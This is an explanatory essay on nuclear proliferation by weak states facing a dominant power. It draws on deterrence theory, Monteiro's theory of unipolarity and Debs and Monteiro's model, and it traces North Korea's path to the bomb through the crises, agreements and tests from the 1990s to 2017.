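# Nuclear weapons as weak states' answer to a dominant power

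## What can a nuclear weapon do for a state that would lose a war with a superpower?

Governments have wanted nuclear weapons for prestige, for leverage over a neighbour and for protection. Protection is the obvious motive for a state that is on bad terms with a far stronger one and has no ally able to shield it. Since the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the far stronger state has usually been the United States. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea were all at odds with Washington for long stretches, and each ran a nuclear programme that American officials regarded as a route to the bomb, but only North Korea built one.

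A weak state can do little to close the gap in ordinary military strength. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro notes in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that Iraq entered the 1991 Gulf War with the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 tanks, and that American forces drove it out of Kuwait with 148 combat deaths. Where American troops met more Iraqis, American losses were no higher and Iraqi losses were heavier. A weak state can therefore buy a bigger army and still lose, but nuclear weapons offer it protection that does not depend on winning.

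### Hurting without winning

A state with nuclear weapons can "do monstrous violence to the enemy without first achieving victory", as the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book on military strategy. Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, from the power to hurt, which influences the enemy's choices by threatening suffering. In the great wars of the past, a state generally had to beat the opposing army before it could do decisive harm to the nation behind it. In the First World War, the Germans could not get at French civilians until they had broken the Allied lines. Hitler's V-2 rockets did fly over the defending armies, but they carried too little explosive to force Britain to terms, a limit that nuclear warheads removed.

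Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening consequences that the attacker will not accept. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, describes two forms of it. Denial convinces the attacker that it will fail on the battlefield. Punishment threatens something the attacker values more than victory, such as its cities. A weak state has poor prospects of denial against a superpower, but it can threaten punishment even if it would lose the war, which is why nuclear weapons appeal to weak states.

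A simplified calculation shows how deterrence by punishment works and where it can fail. Suppose the stronger state values victory at V and would suffer harm H if a warhead hit one of its cities or an ally's. Let p be the chance of that happening if it attacks. Ignoring the ordinary losses of war, attacking is worthwhile only if V is greater than p × H. If H is fifty times V, even a one-in-ten chance of retaliation makes the expected harm five times the value of victory, whatever the size of the weak state's army. But p is the product of three chances, and deterrence fails if any of them is zero: that a weapon survives the opening strikes, that it reaches its target, and that the weak state's leaders fire it knowing the stronger state would retaliate.

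Schelling adds that the target must believe it can escape the pain by complying. If a leader seems likely to launch whatever happens, the stronger state has no reason to hold back.

### Deterring an invasion and forcing a concession

Besides protecting itself, a weak state might hope to use nuclear threats to get American troops out of its region or sanctions lifted. Scholars call this compellence, which means using threats to make another state change course, and they generally find it harder than deterrence.

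In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) tested whether nuclear weapons help states coerce others, using 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded something and threatened force if the target refused. Nuclear-armed states got their way no more often than others, even when they had nuclear superiority over the target. Some earlier studies had found that nuclear states win more crises, but about 85 percent of the crises in one widely used database involve no coercive threat. That database counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing of Moscow.

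Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the result by arguing that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory or freeing hostages, since they may destroy what is in dispute. A state that used them for gain would face isolation, and other states would arm or ally against it. The state making the demand also seldom has its own survival at stake, so the target has good reason to doubt the threat. China's arsenal did not get Vietnam out of Cambodia in 1979, and the American arsenal did not free the hostages in the Tehran embassy. A government facing invasion and overthrow does have its survival at stake and has little left to lose by firing, so its threat is easier to believe.

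Not everyone accepts so sharp a contrast. The data set includes about 50 demands by nuclear-armed states, even if nobody invoked nuclear weapons in the dispute. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked only for demands backed by an open or tacit nuclear threat and found ten since 1945. They put the success rate at 30 percent, counting as successes the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying one would change the rate by ten percentage points.

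Their explanation, which they restate in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), depends on whether the target expected the threat. A target that expected it could have backed out early, so one that stayed in is probably committed enough to make the outcome hard to predict. If the threat comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan, the balance of nuclear forces directly affects the outcome. A weak state gains nothing from surprise against an opponent with thousands of warheads. Its best hope of winning a concession is to care more about the issue than the superpower does and to make that plain. Such cases are much rarer than those in which its own survival is at stake.

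### Dominant states, hegemons and minor powers

Much of the vocabulary for these unequal contests comes from Monteiro's 2011 article *Unrest Assured*, which is about unipolarity, a distribution of power with only one great power. Monteiro's term for that power is the dominant state. It is far stronger than any other state but cannot control them all. If it could control how every other state behaves abroad, it would be a hegemon, and Monteiro's theory would no longer apply. The United States was dominant in this sense after the Cold War. Even in 2011, scholars disagreed about how long that would last, with China already rising.

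Monteiro divides all countries other than the dominant one into major and minor powers. A country is a major power if it could deter any state, including the dominant one, which requires a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. By this definition, North Korea is a major power and Japan, despite its vastly larger economy, is a minor one. Most minor powers accommodate the dominant state. Those that resist it are called recalcitrant states, and Monteiro argues that in a unipolar world they have no rival great power to turn to for protection.

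Monteiro asks readers to judge these definitions by their usefulness. But one of them, which counts every nuclear-armed state as a major power, rests on the large assumption that even a small arsenal can deter the United States.

### From civil technology to a force that survives

A state acquires nuclear weapons gradually, often starting with technology that has civilian uses. Plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for weapons, and reactors produce plutonium, which a state can separate from the used fuel. Weapon-grade uranium and plutonium are the fissile material at the core of a bomb, and obtaining enough of either is usually the main obstacle. The state must then turn the material into a warhead, fit the warhead to a missile or an aircraft, and protect part of the force from attack. A state can therefore have material for more warheads than it has built. Kristensen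 and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that in January 2026 North Korea had enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but had assembled around 60.

A state can also stop short of building a weapon. Nuclear latency is the capacity to build weapons without having built them, and some industrial countries, such as Japan, have it largely as a by-product of civil nuclear power. Hedging means deliberately keeping the option open. Perkovich (2026) writes in *How the Iran War undermines the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that Iran's leaders secretly began work on enrichment during the war with Iraq (1980–88) to have a weapon option if the country ever again faced massive aggression. A threshold state has gone further and could build a weapon soon after deciding to. Outsiders struggle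 to tell hedging from an ambitious energy programme because much of the equipment is the same and the difference lies in what the leaders intend.

Even a finished bomb may not deter. Schelling compares nuclear rivals to two gunfighters in a Western town, either of whom can kill the other and survive by drawing faster. A few bombs at a known airfield may even invite attack, since an enemy that destroys them in time escapes retaliation. A state needs second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate. Submarines, mobile launchers and concealment all help forces survive. Britain, for example, keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the wish for a secure second strike is perhaps the most important reason all nine nuclear-armed states keep modernising their forces.

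Until a weak state has such a force, its nuclear programme can provoke the attack that its leaders fear. In the calculation above, p stays at zero until some weapon can survive and reach a target, and then it jumps. A dominant state that is ever going to use force has good reason to do so before the jump. In Monteiro's account, the dominant state demands a halt because it expects a nuclear-armed opponent to be almost immune to coercion or overthrow, a change that would be "all but irreversible". The weak state knows that it would probably lose a war over the demand, but it refuses because giving in would certainly leave it exposed. Monteiro concludes that preventive war, begun to stop an opponent from growing stronger, is likely.

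The pressure to attack should be greatest when the weapon is almost ready. While it is years away, the dominant state can try sanctions or wait for the programme to fail. Once it is months away, a dominant state that waits may lose its chance to attack with tolerable consequences. Monteiro illustrates this argument with cases but considers the unipolar era too short for a proper test. The dangerous period also has no clear boundaries. An attacker unsure whether a first bomb already exists may hold back, while one that knows the bombs are few and exposed may still strike after the first test.

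Perkovich, writing during the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, argues that adversaries of either country who seek the bomb will face sanctions, sabotage and eventually bombing before they have a deterrent that can survive an attack. In this account, North Korea escaped partly because it had weapon-usable plutonium before anyone detected it and partly because it could devastate nearby Seoul in retaliation.

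### The treaty and the nine nuclear-armed states

The main legal barrier along this route is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. Perkovich describes it as a bargain. The states that had nuclear weapons by 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) would work towards disarmament, and members that gave up the option of building them would gain security and help with civil nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that those members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can report a breach, such as Iran's covert work, but stopping one is up to governments. The treaty also leaves hedgers a good deal of room, since it does not forbid enrichment under inspection and lets a member withdraw on three months' notice.

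Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are now outside the bargain. The figures below are for the start of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026), a tally by the Federation of American Scientists. The military stockpile is the number of warheads available to the armed forces, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

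| State | Military stockpile | Total warheads | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Recognised nuclear state |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Recognised nuclear state |
| China | 620 | 620 | Recognised nuclear state |
| France | 290 | 370 | Recognised nuclear state |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Recognised nuclear state |
| India | 190 | 190 | Never joined |
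| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Never joined |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 |
| **World** | **9,745** | **12,187** | |

SIPRI's world totals are identical, but Kristensen and Korda work on both counts, so the match does not independently confirm the figures. Most of the nine governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and the estimate of its arsenal is based on its plutonium production, its missiles and aircraft, and American intelligence assessments. North Korea is the clearest case on the list of a recalcitrant minor power that built the bomb after the Cold War. The American stockpile is about sixty times the size of North Korea's.

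## Does the dominance of one state give weak states more reason to seek the bomb?

Monteiro argues that in a world with one great power, the states it threatens have more reason to want nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, a government at odds with Washington could often turn to Moscow for arms, and an American attack on it might have drawn in the Soviet Union. Monteiro illustrates the loss of that protection with a remark by Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, after the 1991 Gulf War. "We don't have a patron anymore," Aziz complained, adding that none of it would have happened if the Soviets had still been Iraq's patron.

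### From uncertainty to war

No government can be sure what another will want in ten years, but Monteiro gives two reasons why this uncertainty matters more when one state is dominant. First, the dominant state has no rival to restrain it, so its moderation today is weak evidence of how it will behave later. The theorist Kenneth Waltz had already made this point about the United States in 2000. Second, smaller states can no longer ally with another great power, which was their usual protection against a change in a stronger state's intentions.

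Most states accommodate the dominant state and accept some loss of freedom abroad. Nuclear-armed states can do this with little risk, since they will survive even if relations worsen. Accommodation is risky for the others, and a few refuse it. Monteiro expects refusals mainly from the regional rivals of the dominant state's allies, because the alliance supports a regional order that these rivals dislike. Governments that place little value on the existing order will take large risks to change it. Japan attacked an opponent it knew was stronger in 1941, as did Egypt and Syria in 1973.

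A weak state that resists the dominant power ends up in what Monteiro calls extreme self-help. No authority stands above states to protect it, it cannot know the dominant state's intentions, and it cannot deter a great power alone. Weak states have always faced those conditions, but under unipolarity they also have no other great power to sponsor them, and lesser powers make poor substitutes. In 1999 Serbia hoped that Russia would get NATO to stop bombing it over Kosovo, but by mid-May Moscow was pressing Serbia to accept a settlement.

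The weak state therefore has to rely on its own arms. Monteiro expects it to strengthen its conventional forces, prepare to fight by unconventional means and, most likely, try to acquire nuclear weapons that can survive an attack. The dominant state fears that it will lose its power over the regime, that the weak state's neighbours will arm in turn, and that one successful act of defiance will encourage a wider coalition against it. These fears add to its motive for preventive war.

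In Monteiro's account, the war then leads other recalcitrant states to conclude that they need a deterrent soon, and they have a better chance of finishing one if the fighting ties down much of the dominant state's army. This is the least certain step in the argument, because the war also shows these states the dangers of trying to build a bomb. By Monteiro's own account, Libya gave up its programme shortly after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, under an implicit threat of force.

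### Dominance and disengagement

How much weak states have to fear depends partly on what the dominant state does with its power. Under a strategy of defensive dominance, it tries to keep borders, alignments and the distribution of power as they are. Under offensive dominance, it tries to change at least one of them in its favour. Under disengagement, it lets other states change them. Monteiro classifies American strategy from 1990 to 2001 as defensive almost everywhere except Africa, from which the United States largely withdrew after 1994. American strategy was offensive in the Middle East from late 2001 to 2005.

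An offensive strategy by the dominant state alarms weak states. Monteiro argues that a defensive one does too, since nobody can be sure that it will last. The timing of North Korea's programme fits both claims. Through the 1990s, Pyongyang kept the programme going but avoided openly rushing to build a weapon, which might have provoked a war. It moved quickly once American strategy changed in late 2001.

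Iran is a less clear case. Monteiro links the new momentum of its nuclear programme after the Cold War mainly to the larger American presence in the Gulf. But he also lists the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 and the death in 1989 of a supreme leader who opposed nuclear weapons and was succeeded by one who favoured them. A hostile neighbour and a change of leader would have mattered whether the world had one great power or two.

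Disengagement would calm the dominant state's enemies only if that state pulled its troops and guarantees out of every region except its own, since a partial withdrawal would leave weak states wondering when it might come back. But a complete withdrawal would alarm its friends. The political scientist Robert Lieber, whom Monteiro quotes, expected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to have strong motives to build nuclear weapons if the Americans left. Disengagement would therefore shift the pressure to seek the bomb from the dominant state's enemies to its former allies. In a 2013 outline of *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro still recommended that the United States adopt a defensive strategy and tolerate other countries' economic growth, and he accepted that this would bring frequent conflict with recalcitrant minor powers.

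### Would the spread of weapons bring peace?

Waltz agreed about the incentives, and in a 2011 interview he called a nuclear force the only reliable way to deter a dominant power. The scholar Campbell Craig had used similar reasoning in 2009 to argue that American dominance would cause nuclear weapons to spread, and that the result would be a peaceful unipolar world. Monteiro objects that Craig overlooks the danger of preventive war while each state is still building its arsenal.

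William Wohlforth, the best-known defender of the view that American preponderance discourages war, points out in a review of Monteiro's article that reliable security guarantees are scarce in any international system (Wohlforth 2012). If Moscow's clients could never count on Moscow, they lost less when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 than Monteiro's theory implies. Their alliances may not have made them safer anyway, since many scholars think that superpower rivalry made regional wars deadlier. Any claim that unipolarity makes things worse implies a comparison with other systems, and Wohlforth suggests comparing cases from different periods that are otherwise as similar as possible. Monteiro's article does not do this for nuclear programmes.

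The two also disagree about whether the period was violent. Monteiro calculates that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. In earlier periods the great powers had been at war for 16 to 18 percent of their years. Wohlforth calls this a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan" and replies that on almost any other measure, such as the number of wars or people killed, the world had never been so peaceful. These positions are compatible, because a world with fewer wars can still be more dangerous for the few governments that the dominant state regards as enemies. Monteiro's argument about the bomb concerns those governments.

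### Wanting a bomb and getting one

Monteiro's theory explains why weak states want nuclear weapons better than it explains why so few have them. He took up the second puzzle with Alexandre Debs. Monteiro and Debs (2014) gave an early version of their answer in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, observing that only very powerful states and weak states without ironclad guarantees have judged the bomb essential to their security. In *Nuclear Politics*, Debs and Monteiro (2016) developed this idea into a theory with two conditions, willingness and opportunity.

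A state is willing to build a bomb if the security it would gain is worth more than the programme costs. The gain is larger if the threat is serious, the state's conventional forces are weak, and no ally protects it. The state has the opportunity to build a bomb if its enemies would rather live with the bomb than fight a war to prevent it. Conventional weakness therefore makes the bomb more valuable to the state but also makes a preventive war easier for its enemies.

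A fully dependable ally removes a state's wish for a bomb, while an undependable one leaves the wish in place but may still deter attacks on its nuclear programme. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states that get the bomb face a grave threat and reach it by one of two routes. Some are strong enough to make an attack on them unattractive, as the Soviet Union was in the 1940s. Others have partial cover from a protector they do not trust, as Israel did in the 1960s and Pakistan in the 1980s. Neither route is open to the states with the strongest motive. Nuclear weapons may be the weapons of the weak, Debs and Monteiro write, but "the weak (and unprotected) cannot get them".

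### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose a dominant state and a weak one divide something worth 100 each period, such as influence over a region. The weak state gets 10 without nuclear weapons and would get 40 with them. Building them takes one period and has a one-time cost of 100. Both states discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so a gain of 10 in the next period is worth 9 now.

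Staying unarmed for ever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100 to the weak state. If it builds, it gets 10 and pays 100 in the first period, then gets 40 in every later one:

10 − 100 + (0.9 × 40) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 270

The weak state is willing to build because 270 is more than 100. The dominant state would lose 30 in every later period, which is worth (0.9 × 30) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 270 today. This equals the weak state's payoff from building only by coincidence. If an attack would end the programme for good, the dominant state prefers to attack whenever it would lose less than 270 from war.

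If war costs the dominant state 150, it would attack, and a weak state that foresees the attack saves its money and does not build the bomb. The threat of force has decided the outcome, but the historical record contains no ultimatum or air raid. Debs and Monteiro think much of the success of American non-proliferation policy is invisible in this way. This also makes their theory hard to test, since a state that gave up out of fear looks much like one that was never very interested.

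Changing two of the numbers reproduces the rest of the theory. In the table, a sponsor increases what the weak state gets while unarmed and raises the cost of attacking it, but the armed share stays at 40 and the programme still costs 100.

| Weak state's position | Share while unarmed | Weak state's gain from arming, before costs (also the dominant state's loss) | Cost of war to the dominant state | Result |
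|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sponsor | 30 | 90 | 300 | Does not want the bomb |
| Unreliable sponsor | 20 | 180 | 300 | Builds it |
| No sponsor, cheap to attack | 10 | 270 | 150 | Wants it but would face attack |
| No sponsor, costly to attack | 10 | 270 | 300 | Builds it |

When a state loses a reliable sponsor, it wants the bomb more but also becomes easier to attack. Unipolarity could therefore raise the demand for nuclear weapons without adding any nuclear-armed states, so a low number of new arsenals does not refute Monteiro. The example leaves out bargains in which the dominant state offers the weak one a larger share for staying unarmed.

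### Attacks on states that are not building

In the example, the dominant state knows exactly what the weak one is doing. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) ask what happens when it does not. Their model predicts peace if every investment in arms is visible, because the threat of war deters any attempt to shift the balance. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to finish a weapon before its enemies find out. Because its enemies know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

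Let q be the probability that a hidden programme exists. In the example, attacking is now worthwhile for the dominant state if the losses from war are less than q × 270. If those losses are 150, the state would need to be about 56 percent sure that the programme exists. If they are only 54, a probability of 20 percent is enough, and a government that attacked every suspect at that level would hit a state with no programme four times out of five. Military superiority reduces the losses from war, so the dominant state needs less certainty before an attack is worthwhile.

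Hidden programmes also prevent either side from settling on a fixed policy. If the dominant state always attacked its suspects, none of them would waste money on a programme, and it would have no reason to attack. But if it never attacked, they would all build. Game theorists therefore assume that each side acts unpredictably. In the simplest case, where the dominant state has no intelligence, the weak state builds just often enough to make attacking and waiting equally bad for its opponent. The probability that it builds, q, then equals the cost of war divided by 270. A lower cost of war therefore means fewer hidden programmes and a higher proportion of attacks on states that have no programme.

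Debs and Monteiro see the 2003 Iraq war as a mistake of this kind. Giving up its programme protects a weak state only if the dominant state can see that it has done so.

They doubt that any state could hide a programme until it had a finished bomb. No state facing a credible threat of attack has done so yet, and they expect surveillance and inspections to prevent it in future. But a state may not need to hide everything. Undetected plutonium helped North Korea escape attack, though it was well short of a complete secret arsenal.

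### The record before and after 1991

In a roundtable on Monteiro's book by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), the political scientist Michael Beckley called it an "inconvenient fact" that no country had begun a new nuclear weapons programme since 1991. One might expect more weak states to have started trying after that date if unipolarity gave them more reason to seek the bomb. All the recalcitrant states that Monteiro discusses began their programmes during the Cold War. Beckley argues that countries seek nuclear weapons mainly to counter local threats, which exist however many great powers there are. He also thinks a dominant state has less reason to attack minor powers, because without a rival it has little at stake in remote regions.

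Monteiro replied that Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea already had programmes when the Cold War ended. Few other recalcitrant states could have started one, so a count of new starts is bound to be low. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the theory somewhat. If all four states already wanted the bomb while the Soviet Union existed, unipolarity can at most have strengthened that desire, which a count of programmes can't measure.

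The number of nuclear programs started may not be quite zero, either. Debs and Monteiro include Syria among the countries whose nuclear work had a military side. Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, and American officials said construction had begun in about 2001. The case fits both Monteiro's argument, because Syria was on bad terms with Washington, and Beckley's, because Syria had been in conflict with nuclear-armed Israel for decades.

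Debs and Monteiro examine 27 countries that worked towards nuclear weapons at some point, some seriously and others hardly at all. Ten succeeded: today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Eight of the ten had their first weapon well before the Cold War ended, and North Korea got its first afterwards. Pakistan is harder to place, because one widely used list of programmes dates its first weapon to 1990 but the country did not test one until 1998. Proliferation slowed sharply after 1991 whichever period Pakistan belongs to. If it belongs to the earlier period, nine states acquired the bomb in the 46 years to 1991, or one every five years, and only one has done so in the 35 years since. If it belongs to the later period, the rates are one every six years and one every seventeen or eighteen.

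Most of the 17 countries that had weapons programmes but never built a weapon, including Sweden, Taiwan and Brazil, had given up by about 1991. Programmes that lasted longer tended to end under pressure. Sanctions after the Gulf War cut Iraq off from the materials it needed, Libya renounced its programme in 2003, and Israel destroyed Syria's reactor. Iran accepted limits in 2015 and came under attack in 2025 and 2026.

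Dominance may have slowed proliferation in more than one way. Debs and Monteiro argue that American allies trust Washington to handle most of the threats they face, while America's adversaries have no nuclear patron and risk a preventive strike. American pressure on both groups also played a part. But proliferation might instead have slowed simply because most states able and inclined to build a bomb had already done so or given up. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

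The claim that no weak, unprotected state has ever built the bomb also calls for some caution, because North Korea looks like an obvious exception. Debs and Monteiro list it among "loose" allies, with China as its unreliable protector, but they credit its success to its ability to damage South Korea with conventional weapons, whatever China did. In Monteiro's theory of unipolarity, North Korea is a recalcitrant minor power without a sponsor. If a state's strength is judged by how much harm would follow from attacking it, North Korea is strong despite its poverty. But counting a state as strong because nobody dared attack it makes the claim true by definition.

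### Statistical studies

Statistical studies include the many threatened countries that never started a nuclear programme, which histories of these programmes rarely cover. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) followed countries year by year from 1945 to 2000 and treated exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one as separate stages. Countries were more likely to advance if they had reached a certain level of economic development and faced rivals or frequent armed disputes. They were less likely to advance if a great power guaranteed their security or they had close economic ties with the rest of the world.

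*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) covers 1939 to 1992 and distinguishes having a weapons programme from possessing a weapon. It finds that security concerns and technological capacity help explain which states start programmes. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics help explain which states end up with weapons.

Both studies support the premise that threatened states without protection want nuclear weapons more, but they provide little evidence about the effect of unipolarity. Jo and Gartzke's data end almost as soon as unipolarity begins. Singh and Way's data cover about ten years of it, during which Pakistan was the only state that might count as having acquired a bomb. These correlations also don't show whether a country without a security guarantee feared the United States itself or a U.S. withdrawal.

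### Fear of Washington and fear of losing it

The effect of American dominance on a weak state depends on whether that state fears a neighbor or the United States itself. Taiwan, worried about China, and South Korea, worried about the North, each took an interest in nuclear weapons in the 1970s as the United States drew closer to Beijing and reduced its commitments in Asia. A stronger United States reassures countries like these as long as it stays committed to them. Monteiro's argument concerns states that feel threatened by American power, including Iraq and North Korea. Since the United States has many more allies than recalcitrant enemies, its dominance could reduce the total demand for nuclear weapons while increasing it among the few states most likely to end up at war with Washington.

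Washington also restrains weak and strong allies by different means. It could stop Taiwan by threatening to withdraw support, because Taiwan was too weak to finish a bomb alone. That threat would not stop an ally strong enough to protect its own programme, and Debs and Monteiro argue that only firmer protection would dissuade it. Researchers disagree about which forms of protection work. One statistical study that Debs and Monteiro cite finds that stationing American troops in a country has no effect on whether it acquires nuclear weapons, but the histories of South Korea and Taiwan suggest that the prospect of losing those troops was a major reason for their interest in the bomb.

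### Motives other than security

Some governments may have wanted the bomb for reasons that had little to do with any enemy. In a 1996 article, the political scientist Scott Sagan described two explanations besides security: scientists, military officers or politicians may push for the bomb because it serves their interests at home, or leaders may want it as a mark of national standing. Sagan considered India's 1974 test largely a product of domestic politics and France's arsenal largely a matter of prestige.

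According to Debs and Monteiro, Brazil wanted prestige, had plentiful uranium, and by the 1980s had mastered the technology for making weapons-grade material. But it faced no serious threat, and it never built a bomb. Debs and Monteiro find no country that acquired nuclear weapons without believing itself in serious danger. This is strong evidence that prestige alone does not lead countries to acquire the bomb, though it depends on reading leaders' perceptions correctly, and leaders who want a bomb for other reasons will usually describe the world as dangerous.

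Economic strategy may also matter. Etel Solingen, another political scientist, argues that governments which rely on foreign trade and investment avoid seeking nuclear weapons because the isolation that follows would hurt them, while inward-looking governments have less to lose. Iraq and Libya were both inward-looking and wanted the bomb. Debs and Monteiro object that neither ever built one, nor did inward-looking Egypt. But their own theory separates wanting a bomb from getting one, so Solingen could be right about why these governments wanted it even if the threat of attack explains why they failed.

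Jacques Hymans, who studies how states run their nuclear projects, explains the failures differently. Projects begun since 1970 have taken far longer than earlier ones, and he blames poor management and weak institutions. Debs and Monteiro answer that bad management can slow a programme, which gives enemies more time to attack, but cannot explain why a government gives up or why an enemy decides to strike. Even so, a government whose project is making little progress has less to lose by bargaining it away. If Hymans is right, some weak states that appear to have yielded to American threats may have given up programmes that were unlikely to produce a bomb.

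## How did North Korea get nuclear weapons without being attacked?

By Hymans's theory, North Korea should have failed to build nuclear weapons. In a 2012 book he described its government as the "ideal-typical" case of a personal dictatorship whose meddling ruins complex projects, and he doubted that it had a usable arsenal. Five years later it tested a bomb with a yield well above 100 kilotons. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, compare the case with the leading explanations of who gets the bomb and find that, according to most of them, the country had little chance of success.

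North Korea is also an awkward case for Monteiro. He considers preventive war likely while a weak enemy of the dominant state is still working on its first weapon, and North Korea spent more than a decade close to having one. The United States considered bombing it in 1994 and discovered its second secret programme in 2002, but never attacked.

### A programme older than American dominance

In the early 1960s North Korea asked the Soviet Union and China for help developing nuclear weapons. Both refused, although the Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and supported a civil programme. China refused again after its own first test in 1964. By the end of the 1970s the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, had decided to go ahead alone. He ordered a plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon that would run on natural uranium and need no heavy water, so that it would depend little on foreign suppliers.

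American intelligence was slow to notice North Korea's weapons program. CIA analysts forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons in the early 1980s saw no basis for believing that North Korea had the facilities or materials for a bomb. In 1985, at American urging, the Soviet Union persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by promising it power reactors. North Korea then put off the required inspections for seven years while it built a plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. The American government concluded only in about 1989 that North Korea was seeking a weapon.

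By then North Korea was losing its protectors. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and both Moscow and Beijing were courting South Korea. According to Monteiro, a weak state that loses its patron should want the bomb more, but North Korea first tried to bargain. It demanded that the United States remove its nuclear weapons from South Korea and give a security assurance. President George H. W. Bush announced in 1991 that he would withdraw such weapons from foreign bases, and the two Koreas agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. When Washington and Seoul also cancelled their joint military exercise for 1992, North Korea signed an inspection agreement.

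### The crisis of 1992–94

The inspectors soon concluded that North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had declared. They found signs that equipment had been removed from the separation plant, and North Korean officials kept them out of suspected nuclear waste sites. In early 1993 the IAEA demanded access to those sites, and Washington and Seoul revived their joint military exercise. North Korea gave notice in March that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

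By the end of 1993 American officials thought North Korea might have enough plutonium for one bomb. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading used fuel from the Yongbyon reactor, from which it could separate more. The United States moved Patriot missile-defence batteries to South Korea, proposed a United Nations arms embargo and considered an air strike on Yongbyon. The defence secretary, William Perry, had already said publicly that force was possible if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

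In June the former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and outlined a deal with Kim Il Sung. North Korea would admit inspectors, leave the reactor unfuelled and separate no more plutonium, in return for high-level talks. Kim died a few weeks later, and his son Kim Jong Il completed the negotiations.

### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities and stayed in the NPT. The United States promised heavy oil, help obtaining two light-water power reactors, an assurance against nuclear attack, the removal of sanctions and, eventually, normal diplomatic relations. The freeze lasted eight years.

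Neither government kept to the spirit of the deal. Partly because of opposition in Congress, the United States was late in delivering oil and starting to build the reactors, and it lifted few sanctions. In the late 1990s North Korea began acquiring enrichment technology from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which gave it a second route to the bomb. Miller and Narang agree with the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker that Washington saw the agreement mainly as a way to stop proliferation, while Pyongyang thought its core was the promise of normal relations.

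President Bill Clinton's administration saw signs of the enrichment work but kept negotiating, because the plutonium programme frozen by the deal was much more dangerous. George W. Bush's administration demanded wider inspections and limits on conventional forces, and Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Its enrichment programme was rudimentary, but the dispute ended the freeze on a plutonium programme that was close to producing a bomb. The United States stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and restarted work at Yongbyon.

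### From withdrawal to long-range missiles

At the end of 2004, the head of the IAEA thought North Korea probably had enough plutonium for four to six bombs. China hosted talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia, and in September 2005 North Korea agreed in principle to disarm. But it objected strongly to new American financial sanctions, and in October 2006 it carried out its first nuclear test. The yield was under a kiloton, which suggests the bomb did not work properly. A second freeze, agreed in 2007, broke down the following year over inspections and delays in American concessions.

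Kim Jong Un succeeded his father in December 2011. After a short-lived agreement in 2012, he stopped negotiating seriously. North Korea had tested a second bomb in 2009, and it tested four more between 2013 and September 2017. That year it also successfully tested two types of intercontinental missile, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026).

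Kim then met President Donald Trump three times in 2018 and 2019. According to a later summary by VOA, the American state broadcaster, the talks failed when Trump rejected an offer to dismantle the main nuclear complex in return for broad sanctions relief. *North Korea's Kim Vows to Meet Trump Again After Summit Collapse* (Lee, Lee and Wadhams, 2019) reported that the two sides gave conflicting accounts of what Kim had demanded. Under the offer, North Korea would have lost a major source of nuclear material but kept the weapons it had already built.

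### Why nobody attacked

Debs and Monteiro argue that North Korea avoided attack because its conventional forces threatened South Korea, above all Seoul. Miller and Narang object that Iraq and Iran could also hurt American allies, with conventional or chemical weapons, yet neither got the bomb. They also find the argument nearly circular. But they accept that the danger to Seoul made American leaders cautious, and geography shows that danger independently of what Washington did, since nearly all of South Korea is within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles.

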